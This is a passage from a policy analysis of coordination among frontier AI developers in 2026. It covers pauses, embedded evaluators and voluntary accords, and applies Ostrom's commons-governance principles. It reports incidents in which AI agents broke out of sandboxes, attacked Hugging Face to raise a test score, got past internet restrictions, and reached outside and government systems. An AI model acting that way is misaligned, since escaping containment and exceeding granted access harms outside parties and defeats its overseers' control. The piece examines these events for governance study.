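Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards that its models need at each level of capability. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

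Anthropic's reversal is the best evidence in the record for Alexander's view. The company had built its reputation on caution and made a promise that required sacrifice, then withdrew it after its rivals did not bind themselves in the same way. Because the rule was Anthropic's own, nobody outside the company could enforce it.

The new rule resembles how the leading team behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, taking only as much care as its lead allows. The rule is a poor basis for cooperation because it depends on how far ahead Anthropic is rather than on how careful its rivals are. A rival that wanted Anthropic to pause would have to fall behind, not just offer to pause at the same time.

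By June, Anthropic's request was more conditional. It proposed that the leading companies work out together how they could slow down or stop if they had to, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had conceded in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments", and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development.

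OpenAI's own proposal would not have slowed developers down much. A federal body would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the body missed its deadline. OpenAI also asked for legal certainty that developers may collaborate on safety, which would remove some of the antitrust risk.

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in late July. In the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace. More employees signed later. Fortune (2026) notes that the letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told the magazine that such agreement was striking in an industry with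 so many bitter rivalries. The letter gave the companies some reason to think their rivals' staff shared their worries, but it did not commit any company to anything.

### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. They attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to try to get a higher score. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had also moved resources to safety. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of outside organisations.

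OpenAI had a second series of incidents in September. In one, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

The table lists the pauses that followed such problems alongside two that Anthropic announced in November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* give the dates and scope of the August pauses, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* covers GPT-6.1 Astra.

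| Company | What it held back | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Training resumed |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of training | Break-ins by its own models | A pause of several weeks for the riskier training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents that got past its internet restrictions | Unclear in early December |
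| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions in tests | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company | Planned to end in January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | The company wanted to get better at spotting misuse | Still in force at the end of November |

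OpenAI had the strongest commercial reasons to carry on and still stopped more than once, so competition doesn't force developers to sacrifice everything. But its pauses look like time taken to fix its own problems. OpenAI did not present them as part of a deal with other developers, and it decided for itself when to resume. Weeks after it restarted its largest run, another agent got past its controls. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, every developer of similar agents would have stopped in July. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, but this was advice that each company could interpret for itself.

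Outsiders could learn more about the accidents than about the pauses. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face attack. A paused training run is much harder to see, since customers can keep using the existing models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted on 1 December that it was still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause had ended. If journalists can't tell, rivals may not be able to either, and they have no reason to match a pause they can't observe.

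### Altman matches the cheapest step

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei set out three steps. First, frontier companies would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The last two steps needed partners, but Anthropic committed to the first whatever its rivals did.

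Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. This is the clearest case so far of one of the two companies matching the other's move. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any later promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Ostrom's cases also suggest starting with monitoring. But Altman was matching Anthropic's offer, which in September did not include a slowdown of any particular length.

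The other endorsements were vaguer. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's reply, "Dario is right", named no policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them private would protect people from misuse of a released model, but would do nothing about a model that escapes during training, as one had at OpenAI.

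Mark Zuckerberg disagreed more openly. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. His position makes sense if each company has enough reason of its own to be careful. But it is awkward for the other companies, because Meta could stay outside an agreement to slow down and gain from it, as the city of Hawthorne did when its neighbours cut their pumping.

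Governments were no keener on Amodei's proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw an attempt to hold back China's development through technological barriers. That suspicion had some basis, because Amodei wanted talks with China but also wanted to keep advanced chips from it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. A government that hears both requests may doubt that the restraint would be mutual.

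### The accord and the hotline

On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is entirely voluntary, which makes Meta's signature easier to understand, since Zuckerberg could promise to hire an auditor and still reject a slowdown.

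The White House had also just agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports a new series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. It is not clear whether that exchange took place. Amodei praised the hotline in his second essay, at the end of that month. Neither government gave up any capability, but a hotline is the kind of arrangement Schelling and Halperin recommended for countries that remain enemies, because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

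### Whether the evaluators arrived

The promise about evaluators is the easiest to follow up, because two companies made it publicly and others had reason to watch. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business, a standard Accenture would fail.

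The companies were also slow to agree on what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had removed a lot.

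Their worry is reasonable, because an evaluator who worked at one company and then another could carry trade secrets between them. But a detail about how a company trains its models may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so a company that can remove such details has some control over how dangerous it appears.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told reporters they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less, whatever the reason for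 the dismissals. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

AI developers have made some progress in opening themselves to outside scrutiny. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Rivals and governments would need this kind of information to judge the pace of the race. But thezvi thinks the companies are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, and Kumari's November article, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. It is unclear whether the accord has led Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or Nvidia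 to appoint an auditor.

So monitoring came before any joint sacrifice, as Ostrom's work would suggest, but in a weaker form than in her cases. The monitors she studied were users or answered to them, and they could impose fines. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator answers to the company that pays it. The evaluators mostly check whether a company follows its own rules, and the companies have no common rule about pace for them to enforce.

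Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. This weakness in evaluation science may be less of an obstacle to verifying a pause than it seems, because an evaluator would only need to see whether the company was training a model.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January. He said that no accident or near miss had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. This is the best example so far of a developer showing restraint that was not a response to a problem that had already occurred.

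The six-week delay probably set Anthropic back, but by less than six weeks. If the leading American companies are three months apart, six weeks is half a typical lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic also used the delay to move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and to fix over 18,000 security problems. Some of that work would have been worth doing anyway. The company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

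No rival is known to have waited as Anthropic did. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases show what Anthropic risked by waiting, but not that Google sped up in response, because it must have started work on the models long before.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, but safety research can go ahead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that this is hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous levels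 of capability, the waits would total only 12 weeks. The actual delay would be shorter because the previous model can keep working on capabilities during each wait.

Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait two weeks alone, but would accept a wait four to six times as long if the law bound its rivals too, as collective-action theory would predict. Part of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new rule, since Amodei calls the two-week period an experiment that may grow.

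A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether others are applying the same standards. They proposed shared capability thresholds. Before crossing each one, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate.

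They suggested *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a possible measure. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. In principle, this measure could provide a threshold that everyone can see before they reach it, which groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments lacked.

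OpenAI's proposed limit would be easy to get round, though. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model more capable. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its private code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the plan names nobody to verify compliance and sets no consequence for a breach. Amodei, by contrast, would give government agencies or licensed testers the power to block a model.

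### Cooperation, publicity or protection

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, then both promised to admit evaluators, and by November both had described a pause as a sacrifice and asked for common rules. This can be read as the start of cooperation, since players in a repeated game often begin with small moves that lose them little if the other side doesn't reciprocate. But the companies stopped matching each other once a move meant giving up something substantial. None of the pauses was an offer to stop on a certain date if a named rival did the same.

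Others see publicity as the motive. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale, and the company had filed draft papers for one. The long argument over what evaluators may publish also fits this view, since a company that mainly wanted to look open would promise access and then limit it. But the second essay, with its news of a delayed model, came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to promote the sale. OpenAI also shelved a model, which a company doesn't need to do just to look responsible.

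A third reading is that the leading companies want protection from newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes the same complaint about Amodei's plan, saying that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. A post on the blog Continuations, arguing for a slowdown, says it would be good business for every AI company, because customers have yet to absorb what existing models can do and each new model needs more capital. If so, companies could be sincere about the danger and still profit from an agreement, as a cartel profits from holding back output.

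OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would spare it some regulation. But Amodei wants states to remain free to go further and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, neither of which favours an established company. His waiting period would also mainly burden the leading company, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a company six months behind could use the time to catch up. Audits, however, cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they would be hardest on a newcomer that had just grown big enough to need them.

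## Ostrom's framework and polycentric governance applied to AI

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in internal tests, although no outside rule is known to have required this. Another company with the same results might have gone ahead. Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework helps explain why people make such choices and identify which rule would have to change for them to choose differently.

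*Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Ostrom, 2011) distinguishes frameworks from theories and models. A framework lists the factors to examine, a theory identifies which of them matter most, and a model, such as the prisoner's dilemma, makes assumptions precise enough to yield a prediction. The Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework makes no predictions by itself, but it makes important factors harder to overlook, such as who else has to agree to a decision.

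### The parts of the framework

Ostrom's framework centres on the *action situation*, any setting in which people's choices affect one another. Physical conditions, the community and its rules shape it. The relevant rules are the *rules-in-use*, the ones people would cite if a colleague asked them to justify what they did. A safety policy on a company's website is a rule-in-use only if managers follow it even when that means giving up a launch.

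Cole (2017) argues in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* that this part of the framework is underdeveloped. It is also hard to apply from outside. Ostrom advises researchers to spend time on site because people often don't write such rules down or even think of them as rules. An embedded evaluator could spend that time inside an AI company, though journalists can't.

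People's choices lead to outcomes. An analyst can judge these by how efficient and fair they are, how well they fit the values of those involved, whether officials answer to the public, and whether the arrangement can cope with change. People may then revise the rules.

Ostrom's framework divides decisions into three levels. A company makes an *operational* choice when it decides whether to release a model. Its board makes a *collective-choice* decision when it rewrites the safety policy, and a legislature makes a *constitutional* one when it decides who may write such policies. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) uses these levels to compare AI policy in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. When Amodei asked for a law on waiting periods, he was trying to move a decision up from the operational level, where Anthropic could bind only itself.

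### A failed test before a release

Suppose an American company is about to release a model when a test shows that the model sometimes exceeds the limits on what it may do. A fix would take three months. Each of Ostrom's seven kinds of rule governs one part of this situation.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | The company's position | A possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who can take part | Anyone with enough money and chips | Developers need a licence |
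| Position | Which roles exist | Managers, safety staff and outside evaluators | A new role of release inspector |
| Choice | What each role may, must or must not do | Managers may release the model anyway | They must wait until it passes |
| Information | Who must know what, and what stays secret | The company controls much of what outsiders learn | It must publish the failed test |
| Aggregation | Whose agreement a decision needs | Only the company's | An inspector must agree too |
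| Scope | Which outcomes the rules cover | The release, but not the company's own use of the model | Both |
| Payoff | Who gains and who pays | The company bears only part of the harm from an accident | It pays for more of the harm |

These are categories, and each leaves plenty of room for detail. Ostrom's team found 112 different choice rules among the shared resources it studied.

Let *g* be what the company gains by releasing the model now instead of in three months, and *d* the amount by which the fix lowers the chance of a serious accident. An accident would cost the company *L* and other people *H*, and the company has to pay a share *s* of the harm to others. It does better by waiting if

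*d*(*L* + *sH*) > *g*

Suppose the early release is worth $300 million to the company, of which $200 million comes from customers taken from rivals. The fix would lower the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%, and an accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion. If the company pays nothing towards the harm to others, waiting saves it an expected $200 million (4% of $5 billion). This is less than the $300 million it gains by releasing early, so it releases the model, even though waiting would spare others $800 million in expected harm.

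| Change to the rules | Gain from releasing now | Saving from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $200 million | Release |
| An evaluator watches but can't object or publish | $300 million | $200 million | Release |
| The company must publish the result, which puts off a fifth of the extra business | $240 million | $200 million | Release |
| The company pays 6% of the harm to others | $300 million | $248 million | Release |
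| It must publish the result and pay the 6% | $240 million | $248 million | Wait |
| Rivals whose models fail the same test must wait too | $100 million | $200 million | Wait |

Publication and liability change the decision only together. Ostrom likewise writes that the effect of one rule may depend on the others in force. The last change works because it removes the gain from overtaking rivals, as Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing would, but it does nothing about a rival whose model passes.

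All of this depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. If it thinks the fix would only lower the risk from 2% to 1%, waiting saves it $50 million, and it releases the model under every rule in the table. An aggregation rule avoids this problem because the company's estimate no longer determines whether the model is released. *Polycentric Governance of Sentient Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a preprint, proposes that independent experts paid by the state should have the final say over commercial release. They would not depend on the company for their income, but they might be too cautious, since people would blame them for an accident and hardly notice if a useful product came out late. Control over commercial release also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

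### Many centres that form a system

Ostrom's eighth principle, on organisations nested inside larger ones, grew out of work on cities. In 1961 her husband Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren examined American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities, counties and special districts provided services side by side. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted to merge the governments. The three researchers called such areas *polycentric*, meaning they had many formally independent centres of decision-making. These centres could work as a system, but only if they took account of each other when they competed, made contracts with each other, or had somewhere to take their disputes.

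In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments to test the case for merging them. They found no large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across several measures. The most efficient metropolitan areas had many departments on patrol but only a few organisations running radio communications and crime laboratories.

Ostrom later extended the idea to climate change. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), she argued that a single global policy was unlikely to create enough trust for people and companies to cut emissions. She wanted experiments at many levels, with monitoring and shared information so that each could learn from the others. In *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, Cole (2015) wrote that the lack of progress in global negotiations had led scholars to look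 for policies that could work below the global level. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* goes further than Ostrom and claims at least six advantages, including competition and cooperation between decision makers.

The police studies are stronger evidence for polycentric governance than the climate proposal. Residents can compare two police departments and complain about the worse one, or move. A city that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a tiny share of the climate benefit, so it still has the incentive Hardin described to leave the cuts to others. Cleaner local air may offset some of the cost.

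AI governance has many decision-making centres, and some of them take account of each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit evaluators. The hotline between the United States and China would connect two governments that otherwise act alone. But developers have nowhere to settle a dispute about whether one of them has kept a promise.

Turobov (2026) is more optimistic in *Beyond the AI arms race*. His project examined 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. He expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines, but found that they wanted similar things from AI governance. On transparency, for instance, the Asia-Pacific group APEC stresses that officials should keep the final say over decisions made with AI, while the South-East Asian group ASEAN wants people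 to be told when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov calls such arrangements *functionally equivalent*, and thinks countries can cooperate without adopting identical rules. If a political dispute blocks one way of cooperating, they can still use others.

This may well be true of the fields he recommends starting with, such as health, education and farming, where one country's success takes little from another. But his evidence is about what organisations write, and a frontier developer can't use a shared wish for accountability to decide when to stop a training run. Two limits on capability are equivalent only if they stop the same models, whereas two bodies can explain decisions in different ways and both succeed.

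### The eight principles, one by one

Several writers have applied Ostrom's design principles to AI, though mostly to answer questions other than those about the AI race. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, looks for communities that jointly manage data, computing power, models, shared knowledge or energy. He argues that they offer an alternative to markets and state control. His examples include BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer. He claims that the arrangements that last pool several resources, because otherwise a company can regain control through any resource it still owns. The mechanism is plausible, but BLOOM dates from 2022, which is too recent to test a claim about durability, while some of Ostrom's cases had lasted for centuries.

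In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) considers AI agents inside companies. He treats Ostrom's principles as rules that change people's and machines' incentives until they benefit from cooperating, and he expects companies with better rules to spread. Alexander reached a similar view in his essay on slack.

Neither of them assesses the race between frontier developers. The table assesses it for late 2026, treating the margin of safety as the shared resource. The ratings are judgements based on the developers' conduct so far.

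| Principle | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly satisfied | Few companies can train frontier models, but no rule limits who may do so, and nobody knows how large the margin of safety is |
| Rules that suit conditions and match costs to benefits | Partly satisfied | Companies adapt their policies to their own models, but one that waits pays for safety that all enjoy |
| Users can help to change the rules | Partly satisfied | Developers write their own policies but have no common rule about pace, and the public has little say |
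| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Partly satisfied | Evaluators have started work, but the first one at Anthropic answers only to the company that pays it |
| Graduated sanctions | Absent | Breaking a promise mostly brings bad press |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Absent | Companies and their critics argue through the media |
| Government recognition of the right to organise | Partly satisfied | The White House accord encourages companies to police themselves, but competition law may forbid them to agree on pace |
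| Smaller organisations nested in larger ones | Partly satisfied | Companies, states and national governments all make rules, but nothing above governments can enforce any |

The AI industry doesn't fully satisfy any of Ostrom's eight design principles. Cooperation could still succeed, since Ostrom never claimed that a group needed all eight. But four of the principles would be difficult to satisfy even if companies and agencies were better designed.

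### Drawing a boundary around published models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a group of leading developers can't keep anyone from using the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts this limit and proposes governing only the frontier. It argues that nobody can control all AI development because capabilities spread too quickly, and to small developers whom governments can hardly see.

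That boundary moves over time. If published models are a year behind the leaders, anything the leaders can do today will be available to everyone in about a year. Governing the frontier gives people time to prepare defences, which is very valuable if a year is long enough. But this governance can't permanently contain a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level, even if the leaders have since moved beyond it.

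Garrido-Merchán warns against calling published weights a commons. People may use such a model freely but have no say over the data and computing power that produced it, which makes it closer to open access. He notes that computing power is much easier to control, because large clusters of chips can be detected and counted, and only a few manufacturers make them. A boundary around chips would resemble Törbel's rule about winter hay, because it would limit something that is easy to check. It would weaken as developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips, and it wouldn't recall weights already published.

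### Monitoring without starting a sprint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they learn that a rival is close, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies are more willing to hold back when they can see each other's progress. A monitor therefore has to decide which facts to publish. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help is useful to a regulator, but it also helps rivals estimate how much they might lose by slowing down.

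Even if a monitor publishes only whether each company has kept to an agreed limit, the timing of its reports can reveal more. If a company reports a pause as soon as a model reaches a dangerous level, its rivals learn that the model has reached that level. Publishing reports on every company on the same day each month would hide this better, though a monitor should be able to report at other times in an emergency.

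### Graduated sanctions when one failure may be final

Harré illustrates graduated sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in jail. If both players cooperate, each gets one year, and if both defect, each gets two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. Harré then adds a penalty of *λk* years each time a player defects, where *k* is the number of times that player has defected before. Once *λk* is greater than 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

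With *λ* = 0.4, a player facing a cooperative partner saves a full year by defecting the first time, 0.6 of a year the second time and 0.2 the third time. A fourth defection would add time. Harré suggests that players who look ahead will avoid building up penalties. But in his example the penalties apply only when a player defects again, so unless the partner retaliates, a player who looks ahead would defect three times and then cooperate.

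Three thefts of water do little harm to an irrigation system, but if each careless AI release had a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, three of them would have a 27% chance. A penalty high enough to deter the first offence would solve this in theory, but then the sanctions would no longer start small. The penalty also wouldn't deter a company that didn't think it was being careless.

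The small steps could instead come before the dangerous act. A developer that reported late might face extra inspections, one that skipped a test might lose access to some of its chips, and a release that failed an agreed test would not go ahead. Harré gives a similar example from finance, the circuit breakers that automatically restrict trading on stock exchanges when risk passes a set level. He calls them graduated sanctions, although they interrupt the danger more than they punish anyone.

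Garrido-Merchán finds graduated sanctions the least developed of the eight principles in the projects he surveys, where exclusion is usually the only penalty. His ratings are his own judgement, and he calls them "a map, not a measurement". Exclusion has a further problem in a race, because an expelled developer is free to go faster unless it also loses something it needs.

### The people who bear the risk

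In the villages Ostrom studied, the people who wrote the rules were mostly the people who would go hungry if the rules failed. Frontier AI developers could satisfy all eight of her design principles among themselves and still agree to risk everyone else's lives. Ostrom left out cases in which users could seriously harm outsiders, so her evidence can't show that self-government protects outsiders.

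Writers who adapt Ostrom's principles often widen the third one without discussing the change. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) first states that most users of a resource should take part in decisions, then summarizes this as a right for those affected to have some influence. The users and the people affected are nearly the same group in a village irrigation system, but in AI the users are a handful of companies and the people affected are everyone.

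Harré describes an Amazon scheduling algorithm over which the affected workers had no say. It gave them shifts less than eight hours apart, which complied with company policy but led to absences, accidents and protests, and Amazon eventually dropped it. The workers had leverage because the company needed them to turn up. People outside the AI industry have less leverage over a developer, particularly before anything has gone wrong.

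His more hopeful example is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts take part in its decisions, and the community can remove its board. A similar body for AI could give the public seats and a vote on how much risk is acceptable. But companies follow ICANN because their web addresses are of little use outside the shared system. A developer can train a model without such a body's approval, so the public's seats would matter only if a government or a chip supplier enforced the body's decisions.

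### The case against many centres

Emissions add up, so every city that cuts them helps a little, but one careless developer might be enough to cause an AI disaster. Suppose ten countries each have a 1% chance a year of causing one. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If nine of them adopt strict rules and cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 1.9%, over half of which comes from the country without the rules. This is still a large improvement. But if developers move to that country and its risk rises to 9%, the total is 9.8%, slightly worse than at the start.

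Competition between governments is less attractive for AI regulation than it was for police departments. Bad policing in a town harms the town's own residents, who can vote against it, whereas a country with lax AI rules gets the investment while other countries share the danger. A government with a large market can limit this problem by requiring every model sold there to meet its standards, although such a rule may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

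In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew lessons from the history of other international regimes. They thought a central body would have more political power, avoid duplicated work and make it harder for companies and states to pick whichever forum suited them best. But it could be slow and brittle, and a badly designed body that nobody could replace might be worse than fragmentation. They concluded that the details of the design mattered more than whether governance was centralised.

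Critics of polycentric governance also call it slow, because many bodies have to agree. Alanya's fishers took over ten years to get their rules right even without that difficulty. But the speed depends on how many of the bodies must agree. Suppose five independent bodies watch a developer, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a danger within a month. The chance of a pause that month is 97% if any one of them can order it, but only 3% if all five must agree. Letting any one body order a pause also produces more false alarms. If each body wrongly sees a danger in 5% of safe months, the developer has to stop in 23% of them. Bodies that rely on the same tests would make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would help less than these figures imply.

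### A central backstop

Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that it doesn't require every centre to be equal. West Basin's water users wrote their own agreement, and a court then bound the city that refused to sign. Harré describes a similar arrangement in financial trading, where firms limit their own risks, exchanges halt trading when those limits fail, and regulators oversee both.

For AI, a national government could set a few minimum rules, such as which tests a frontier model must pass and who can stop a training run. Companies, states and insurers could add stricter ones. These minimum rules would be easier to correct than an agency in charge of everything, which addresses part of Cihon, Maas and Kemp's worry about locking in a bad design. Many evaluators could try different methods while a few shared laboratories kept the tests comparable, an arrangement that would resemble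 the most efficient police systems. Variety would help where people are still learning, but a limit on dangerous capabilities has to be the same for everyone.

Within one country, a law can serve as the backstop. There is no court to enforce a limit between the United States and China, so each government would have to enforce it on its own companies and verify that the other was doing the same. Control over chips could put pressure on smaller countries that tried to attract careless developers. It would be less effective against China, which has its own reasons to build chips that nobody else can withhold.
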